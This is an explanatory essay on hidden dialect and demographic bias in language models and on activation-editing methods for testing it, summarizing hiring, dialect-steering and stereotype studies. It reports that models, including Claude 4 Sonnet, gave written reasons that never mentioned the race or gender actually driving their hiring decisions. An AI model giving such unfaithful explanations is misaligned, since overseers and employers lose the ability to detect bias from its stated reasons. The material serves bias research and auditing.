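The argument that a hidden association is a risk starts from the claim that a model can give equal outputs while its activations still link a group with a trait. Orgad and colleagues showed with an unchanged RoBERTa that outputs can improve without any internal change. The evidence is much weaker for judgements of competence, because Fuentes and Mueller did not clearly find internal gaps and equal decisions in the same task.

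The argument also holds only if some new context can reveal the association. Retraining one layer revealed it in RoBERTa, and switching off reasoning revealed it in Claude. Fuentes and Mueller point out that fine-tuning and adversarial prompts have brought back other behaviour that developers had trained away, and suggest that hidden bias could return in the same way, though they did not test this.

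Finally, someone has to use the model in such a context. This is likely if the model's weights are public, since thousands of people may adapt it to their own purposes, and less likely if the model only rates one text at a time with a fixed prompt.

Critics of this argument reply that encoding a group signal is not bias. The randomly initialized RoBERTa supports them, since it encoded gender without having learned any stereotypes. They can add that a model has to represent a dialect to understand it. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (Chandna, Bashir and Sen, 2025) reports related evidence from GPT-2 and Llama-2. Disrupting the internal connections most responsible for biased completions also changed the models' performance on recognizing names and judging grammar. Bai and colleagues do not want a model without any associations either, because it might be unable to recognize a stereotype.

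A model needs to represent dialect to understand the habitual *be* in African American English (AAE), so a probe that detects dialect does not by itself show bias. That need does not explain a lower estimate of the writer's competence, which the model can do without. It is harder to tell whether a representation of the stereotype is bias. To notice that a recruiter is marking someone down for their dialect, a model has to represent the fact that people link AAE with low competence. The model need not apply that link to the writer, but a direction in its activations that tracks competence may not distinguish knowing about the prejudice from sharing it.

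The last premise on this side is that only how a model treats people matters. Orgad and colleagues similarly write that without a concrete task "a found intrinsic bias is only theoretically harmful". *The Birth of Bias* (2022) argues that changing an internal representation helps only if that representation is causally linked to what the model does. The premise seems right as a claim about harm. An association that could never affect an output would hurt nobody, and it would not count as underlying bias. But treatment includes what the model will do in tasks that nobody has tested. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how much can be concluded from a limited set of equal scores, and the answer can differ between models.

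### Evidence that would decide a given case

A dialect probe should succeed on a model trained to give equal scores whether or not the bias is gone, so the result would tell researchers little about the bias. They could learn more by comparing the gap in competence projections within matched pairs before and after training. They would also need ratings in formats that the training left out.

| Competence gap in activations | Score gap in untrained formats | Likeliest explanation |
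|---|---|---|
| No | No | The training removed the bias, or left too little to detect |
| Yes | Yes | Superficial parity |
| No | Yes | The direction missed the judgement that matters |
| Yes | No | The model does not use the gap, or the tests missed the tasks where it does |

These explanations are reliable only if the direction is. Researchers should build it from texts that have nothing to do with dialect and check that it predicts the model's ratings of ordinary texts. The competence direction for Llama-3-8B would probably have failed this check. They should rebuild the direction after training, since training may have moved the judgement to a different direction without removing it. The gap should also be larger than the variation that rewording alone produces.

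A variation on Orgad and colleagues' retraining would test how easily the bias comes back. Researchers could fine-tune the model on a small task with no connection between dialect and the correct answer, instead of on biased data. If the score gap returned, the model could not have learned it from the new data.

The hardest case is a competence gap that appears in the model's activations but not in any of its outputs. More probes cannot resolve this case, because probes only detect what the activations represent. Researchers would have to alter the gap in the activations and check whether any output changes.

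## Testing internal causes by changing them

To test whether a competence gap in a model's activations affects its ratings, researchers change the activations partway through a run and let the later layers continue from the altered values. They keep the weights the same and compare the resulting rating with the one the model gives without the change. If the ratings differ, something in the later layers depends on what they changed.

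### Ways to edit an activation

Let $u$ be a direction of length 1, such as the difference between the average activations for two groups of texts, divided by its own length. The projection of an activation $v$ is then $v \cdot u$. *Steering* adds a multiple of the direction to the activation:

$$v' = v + \beta u$$

*Erasure* subtracts everything the activation has along the direction, which leaves a projection of zero:

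$$v' = v - (v \cdot u)\,u$$

*Affine concept editing* moves the projection to a chosen value $b$, such as the midpoint between the projections of the two group averages, $m_1$ and $m_2$:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u, \qquad b = \frac{m_1 \cdot u + m_2 \cdot u}{2}$$

Suppose activations have only two numbers, $u$ is (1, 0), and the group averages along it are 2 and 4, so the midpoint is 3. For the activation (4.5, 1), the affine edit subtracts 1.5 from the first number and gives (3, 1). Erasure gives (0, 1), and steering with $\beta = -1$ gives (3.5, 1).

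Steering shifts every text's projection by the same amount. With $\beta = -1$, the group averages drop from 2 and 4 to 1 and 3, still 2 apart. Steering can test whether a direction affects the output, but it doesn't bring the two groups' activations together unless researchers apply it to only one group. Erasure and affine editing both give every text the same projection. Erasure sets it to 0, which in this example is far from normal for either group, so later layers may handle the activation badly. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that erasure could stop Gemma-3 models from giving valid answers, so they set the projection to the midpoint instead.

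A tester shouldn't apply erasure or affine editing to a competence direction, because a brilliant application and a hopeless one would end up with the same projection. It is safer to edit a dialect direction and watch the competence ratings, or to swap projections within a matched pair. If $v_A$ is the activation for the AAE text and $v_S$ is the activation for its Standard American English partner, the swap is

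$$v_A' = v_A + (v_S \cdot u - v_A \cdot u)\,u$$

In the two-number example from the previous section, the competence direction was (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) after dividing by its length, and the two texts had projections of 3.6 and 2.6. The swap adds 1.0 × (0.6, 0.8) to the AAE activation (3, 1). The result is (3.6, 1.8), which has a projection of 3.6.

In a model trained for score parity, the most informative edit may be a swap that makes equal scores unequal, because it could expose a correction. The toy correction model from earlier judges an AAE text of quality 4 to be worth 3.2, then adds 0.8 when it rates the text in isolation. If a tester replaces the 3.2 with the partner's 4.0, the model still adds 0.8, and the AAE text scores 4.8. In the removal model, the two judgements are already the same, so the swap changes nothing.

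### Finding what to edit

Causal tracing helps researchers choose where in the model to intervene. They first run the model normally and save its activations. Then they run it again with random noise added to the vectors of the words they are studying, which disrupts the output. Finally, they repeat the noisy run many times, each time restoring the saved activation at one layer and token position. If restoring an activation brings back much of the original output, that activation carries information the output depends on. Like token attribution, the method can't be applied directly to a missing "is", because a missing word has no vector to add noise to.

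Sparse autoencoders help researchers choose a direction. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, explain that a single neuron, one of the numbers a layer computes, often responds to several unrelated concepts, because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a much larger set of directions, called features, using only a few for each activation. Each feature then tends to respond to one recognizable concept. A difference in means finds only a direction that researchers thought to look for, but with a sparse autoencoder they can search thousands of features, find an unexpected one, such as a feature for formal vocabulary, and switch it off to see whether the rating changes. The rebuilt activation is only approximate, though, so the features may miss part of what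 the model uses.

### Hiring gaps that returned with realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks used edits of this kind on models that looked fair in a simple hiring test. They gave each of 111 real résumés from information technology workers names and pronouns that signalled a Black or White man or woman. The models answered yes or no to whether the candidate should be interviewed. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs on fairness in hiring.

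In the simple test, the average racial gap was below 2 percentage points in all four open models. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the job's location, the company's name and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. The table shows the gaps when the company was Meta. A positive gap means Black candidates got more interviews than White ones, and all figures are averages over the four instructions.

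| | Mistral Small 24B | Gemma-3 12B | Gemma-3 27B | Gemma-2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial gap, simple prompt | 1.9 | −0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Racial gap, company details | 11.6 | 10.3 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| Racial gap, company details and edited activations | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Interview rate, simple prompt | 86.9% | 85.6% | 92.8% | 95.2% |
| Interview rate, company details | 39.7% | 53.5% | 83.1% | 79.6% |
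| Interview rate, company details and edited activations | 32.9% | 67.0% | 86.7% | 79.3% |
| Points lost on a general knowledge test after editing | 0.1 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when given the same details. Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Passages praising diversity on Meta's careers page might have encouraged this, but the gaps in the three commercial models were about as large after Karvonen and Marks deleted those passages.

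These gaps run in the opposite direction to the bias against AAE, as the hireability gaps for Black-associated names did in Törnberg's study.

The company details also made the models stricter, and that change alone may have produced the gaps. In the simple test, Gemma-2 27B interviewed 95% of candidates, which left few decisions that a small preference could change. The gaps grew most in Mistral Small and Gemma-3 12B, whose interview rates also fell most. These two models may have had the same preference all along, but it became visible only when more candidates were close to the cut-off. This would be the yes-or-no version of the rounding problem. Either way, the simple test would have misled an employer who relied on it.

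### Reasons that left out race and gender

A model's explanation may not reveal such a bias. When the commercial models wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, most of the racial gap disappeared, although GPT-4o's still averaged 3.9 points. The gaps grew again when the prompt told the models to accept only candidates in about the top 10%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's racial gap rose from 2.4 points to 7.8. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and neither check found any mention of race or gender.

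They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which had been trained to reason at length, in a setting where it recommended interviews for Black candidates and women 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, its decision changed with the candidate's name and pronouns, but its reasoning never mentioned demographics. In one case, the model recommended an interview for Tamika Williams and rejected Todd Baker on the same résumé. Both explanations praised the candidate's leadership and noted a military background and a dated résumé format. The model called Williams's skills transferable, but held Baker's lack of experience at a modern technology company against him.

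Some of the 63 changes were probably random, since a model can reverse a borderline decision between two runs on an identical résumé, and an accurate explanation of a random change would not mention race. But random changes cannot produce a consistent 10-point advantage for one group, so at least some of the explanations left out a real cause. A developer who trained a model for equal scores and then checked its written reasons for prejudice could easily miss bias that remained.

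### What the edit changed

Karvonen and Marks built their edit from a different set of texts, short artificial scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending. At each layer, they used the difference between the average activations for Black and White people as a direction for race, and the difference between those for men and women as a direction for gender. They scaled each difference by how much the activations normally vary, which reduced the damage to Gemma-3. Then, at every layer and token position, they moved the activation along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups' averages.

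The average gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting tested, and most fell below 1 point. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel in these averages. Under one of the four instructions, editing increased Gemma-3 12B's preference for women from 3.6 points to 5.4. But its racial gaps, measured under each instruction separately, ranged from 7.2 to 12.6 points before editing and from 0.5 to 2.7 after, so cancellation explains little of the improvement on race.

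The researchers also removed the names and added a line saying that the candidate belonged to the alumni network of either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. Mistral Small and Gemma-3 12B each favoured the Black colleges by 7.6 points. After the edit, they favoured the White colleges by 1.0 and 2.2 points respectively. The colleges may differ in prestige and other ways, but directions built from unrelated texts would be unlikely to close the gap unless the models were using something close to race. This is the study's best evidence that the edit reached a cause of the decisions. Dialect is also an indirect signal of race, so the edit might reduce a dialect gap too, but the study did not test that.

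The edit also changed decisions in ways that fairer treatment of race and gender cannot explain. Gemma-3 12B's overall interview rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Before the edit, the model interviewed 58.6% of Black candidates, the group it favoured. Raising White candidates to the same rate would have brought the overall rate only to 58.6%, so the edit must also have made the model more lenient in general. A control that edited random directions by the same amount would help show which effects are specific to race and gender.

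Karvonen and Marks also used sparse autoencoders to look for early warnings of bias in the simple test. Models whose yes-or-no answers depended more on features related to race or gender seemed to develop larger gaps once the prompt became realistic. If this pattern proved reliable, a developer could detect a hidden bias before it affected any decision. The researchers present the finding as exploratory, because they had few models and many ways to run the analysis, and they could not reliably predict which instructions against bias would fail.

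### Steering models towards AAE

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports the only one of these experiments that edits activations for dialect. It tests how models continue a text, not how they rate its writer. Six open models read the beginning of an AAE tweet and chose between an AAE ending and a Standard American English one. Before any intervention, they chose the AAE ending only 29.5% to 43.8% of the time.

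The researchers averaged the difference between AAE and Standard American English activations over 7,000 pairs to get a dialect direction at each layer. They used causal tracing on another 1,200 sentences to find the four layers that most influenced the preference. They then steered those layers towards AAE, steering the more influential ones more strongly. For comparison, they fine-tuned each model with LoRA on examples whose beginning and ending were both in AAE or both in Standard American English. The table shows how often each model chose the AAE ending after an AAE beginning.

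| Model | Original | LoRA | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3% | 45.1% | 58.3% |
| Phi-3 | 32.6% | 42.7% | 56.9% |
| Mistral | 29.5% | 41.6% | 50.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 43.8% | 50.9% | 66.2% |
| Gemma-3 | 42.9% | 51.8% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41.3% | 53.7% | 65.4% |

Steering gained 18 to 24 points and LoRA 6 to 12. After a Standard American English beginning, the rate at which the steered models chose the matching ending changed by no more than 3 points. Three native speakers compared continuations of 200 AAE passages without knowing which model had written each. They preferred the steered model's dialect in 73.0% of judgements and the original model's in 9.8%. They found the AAE exaggerated in 5.1% of the steered continuations and 35.2% of the original ones.

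Steering pushes towards AAE whatever the user has written, so a strong push can make a model worse at matching Standard American English. At the highest setting, Phi-4 chose the matching ending after a Standard American English beginning only 68% of the time, down from 89%. The choice of layers also matters, but steering four random layers still reduced the models' log-probability bias by about 30% to 70% as much as steering the traced layers did, so influence over dialect is evidently spread through much of the model.

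The LoRA models in this comparison learned to continue text in a matching dialect. Their training included no ratings, and nobody tested whether they judged AAE speakers more fairly. A model that writes fluent AAE could still rate AAE speakers as less intelligent, so the comparison doesn't show that editing activations works better than training for equal scores.

Sentiment labels are the closest these results come to a judgement. Steering raised by 4 to 14 percentage points the share of pairs in which a model gave both dialects the same label, compared with at most 5 for LoRA. In Phi-4, for example, agreement rose from 74% to 86% with steering and to 78% with LoRA. Some of this increase might come from steered models using one label more often, which would raise agreement without making the labels better.

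### When a direction fails in another prompt

An edit that works in one prompt may fail in another. Nguyen and Tan (2025) had two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, decide whether to admit or hire invented applicants whose names suggested their race (*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*). An instruction not to discriminate raised Gemma's bias score for hiring from 8.55 to 20.34. Other instructions brought the score to zero, but only because Gemma then rejected every applicant.

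Nguyen and Tan used an optimization method, distributed alignment search, rather than a difference between averages to find a group of directions in the model's activations that encoded race. They swapped the part of an activation along those directions between two applicants and adjusted the directions to make the model decide as if they had swapped the names. On new examples, the two kinds of swap led to the same decision 74% to 85% of the time. Replacing each applicant's values along these directions with an average over all races reduced Gemma's bias by 37% to 57%.

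Editing the directions Gemma used for race in admissions also reduced bias in hiring. But the edit could fail when the admissions prompt was reworded or stated the applicant's race openly, and the results for LLaMA were even weaker. Gemma may represent race differently in different prompts, or the search may have found directions that fitted one prompt too closely. The second explanation is plausible because the search worked best with 500 directions, which is many for an activation of only 2,048 numbers.

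Karvonen and Marks knew of this problem and built their directions from artificial scenarios partly to test whether they would transfer to real résumés. The directions did transfer. Their models were larger, they edited every layer, and they computed directions by averaging, which leaves less room for overfitting than a search does. It isn't clear which of these differences mattered most. If an edit has no effect in a new format, the model may still be using dialect there along some other direction.

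### Removing a stereotype but keeping recognition

A good edit would stop a model from applying a stereotype without stopping it from recognizing the group. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether this is possible in Gemma-2-9B. They had the model match names to a race or gender, which requires recognition, and match 41 professions to a race or gender, which invites stereotypes. To find the sparse-autoencoder features $f$ behind an answer $y$, they estimated each feature's indirect effect:

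$$\text{IE} = \log p(y \mid f) - \log p(y \mid f \text{ set to } 0)$$

For example, if switching off a feature lowers an answer's probability from 0.35 to 0.20, the feature's indirect effect is log(0.35/0.20), or about 0.56. The researchers switched off the 100 features with the largest effects at each layer.

Switching off the features the model used to link names to race reduced racial stereotyping of professions by 34.2%, while accuracy on names fell by only 2.1%. For gender, stereotyping fell by 6.1% and accuracy rose by 0.8%. So the model uses partly separate features to recognize groups and to stereotype them, although most of the stereotyping remained. Many of the influential features responded to formal phrasing, technical terms and academic language, with no explicit reference to any group. If similar features affect ratings, an edit aimed only at race could miss part of a penalty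 on AAE.

The same method gave much worse results for education. When the model matched professions to the degrees they require, switching off the most influential features increased the distance from real employment statistics by 75.5%, because the model began to answer "Bachelor's degree" for almost everything. Switching off features chosen for their correlation with the answers reduced that distance by 30.7%. The improvement on race was also uneven, because the method reduced stereotyping of engineers and sheriffs but increased it for janitors and carpenters. An edit that lowers average bias can therefore increase bias in particular cases, as training can.

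### Connections that move after fine-tuning

In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) studied a different bias, the tendency to continue "We are so" more positively than "They are so". They prompted four models to consider themselves members of one of 165 groups, such as liberals, nurses or football fans. They then estimated how much each connection between a model's components contributed to the difference.

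A small share of connections accounted for most of the estimated effect, but they were not stable. After the researchers fine-tuned the models to reduce the bias, 98% of GPT-2 Small's 300 most important connections for positive statements about "us" were still in the top 300, but none of Llama-3 8B's were. Fine-tuning Llama-2 7B on the works of Shakespeare, which have nothing to do with the bias, also replaced 98% of its top 300 for those statements. If equal-score training changes the parts of a model that carry dialect bias, that change alone would therefore not prove that the training removed the bias. Researchers would need to compare it with the change caused by unrelated fine-tuning.

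To test whether the connections mattered, Prama and colleagues disrupted the top 1% of them. The bias fell by 3% to 36%, compared with 2% to 10% when they disrupted the same number of randomly chosen connections. The models also became much worse at ordinary language tasks, and the researchers conclude that the bias is entangled with general language ability. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks, because random disruption did similar damage in Llama-2 7B. Performance on a test of common-sense sentence endings fell by 64% after the targeted disruption and by 66% after the random one. Disrupting 1% of the connections seems to damage a model whichever ones the researchers choose. The gentler edits by Karvonen and Marks did far less damage, although they targeted a different bias.

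### What an edit cannot settle

Only people with access to a model's weights can edit its activations, which excludes outside auditors of most commercial models. Even with access, removing a difference between averages can leave other traces of the group. Suppose that along some other direction, half the AAE texts have a projection of −1 and half have 1, while all the Standard American English texts have 0. Both averages are 0, so there is no difference in means to remove, but a later layer could still tell the dialects apart perfectly from the projection's absolute value.

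Researchers also have to judge an edit by the model's outputs. The edited hiring models gave nearly equal interview rates on the prompts Karvonen and Marks tried, but another prompt might bring the gap back, just as it might after training for equal scores. Their evidence is stronger than equal scores in the format used for training, because they built the edit without using the résumés they tested it on, though it still covers only a limited set of tasks.

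A successful edit is more informative than a failed one. If changing a direction closes a gap, and changing random directions by the same amount does not, the model was probably using information along that direction. If the edit does nothing, the model may be using the same information by another route. Very strong edits are also hard to interpret. Fuentes and Mueller found that a large push along a competence direction changed hiring decisions that the direction did not normally explain.

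### A test sequence for a model with equal scores

A developer who has trained a model for score parity can combine these methods, starting with those that take the least effort. Every test is also worth running on the model from before the training, because a test that finds no bias in that model cannot show that the training removed any.

1. Compare the probabilities of all five digits on new matched pairs, in the format used for training. If the dialects differ by more than rewording alone would explain, the model has not reached parity, and there is no need to look for a hidden cause yet. If they match, check that strong and weak texts still get different scores, since a constant model would also pass.

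2. Try formats that the training left out. These could include side-by-side ratings in both orders, estimates in dollars, written recommendations, and hiring prompts strict enough to reject about half the candidates. If a gap that existed before training is still there, the parity is superficial. If the gap is new, the training may have caused it. If there is no gap in any format, the training may have removed the bias or taught the model a correction that works in all of them.

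3. Edit single features of AAE, such as a missing "is", alone and in combination. If some edits raise the score and others lower it, the training left either a rough correction or some of the penalties in place. If no edit matters, it may have removed the bias or cancelled it exactly.

4. Measure competence in the activations, using a direction rebuilt after training from texts that have nothing to do with dialect. The direction has to predict the model's ordinary ratings, or its results mean little. If matched texts have equal projections, the training probably removed the link between dialect and competence, at least along that direction. If the AAE texts still have lower projections, the link is still there, but it may not affect anything the model does.

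5. Swap the projections within matched pairs and see whether the outputs change, with random directions as a control. If this closes a gap found in step 2, the direction carries at least part of the bias. If it raises the AAE text's isolated score above its partner's, the model was correcting for a penalty it still computes. If nothing changes in any format, the remaining difference probably has no effect on these tasks, although it could still matter in others. If step 4 found no difference to swap, the tester can edit the dialect direction instead. A change in competence ratings would then suggest that step 4 missed something, provided that the edited model still understands AAE grammar.

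An outside auditor of a closed model can do only the first three steps, and has to estimate the digit probabilities from repeated runs if the company does not provide them.
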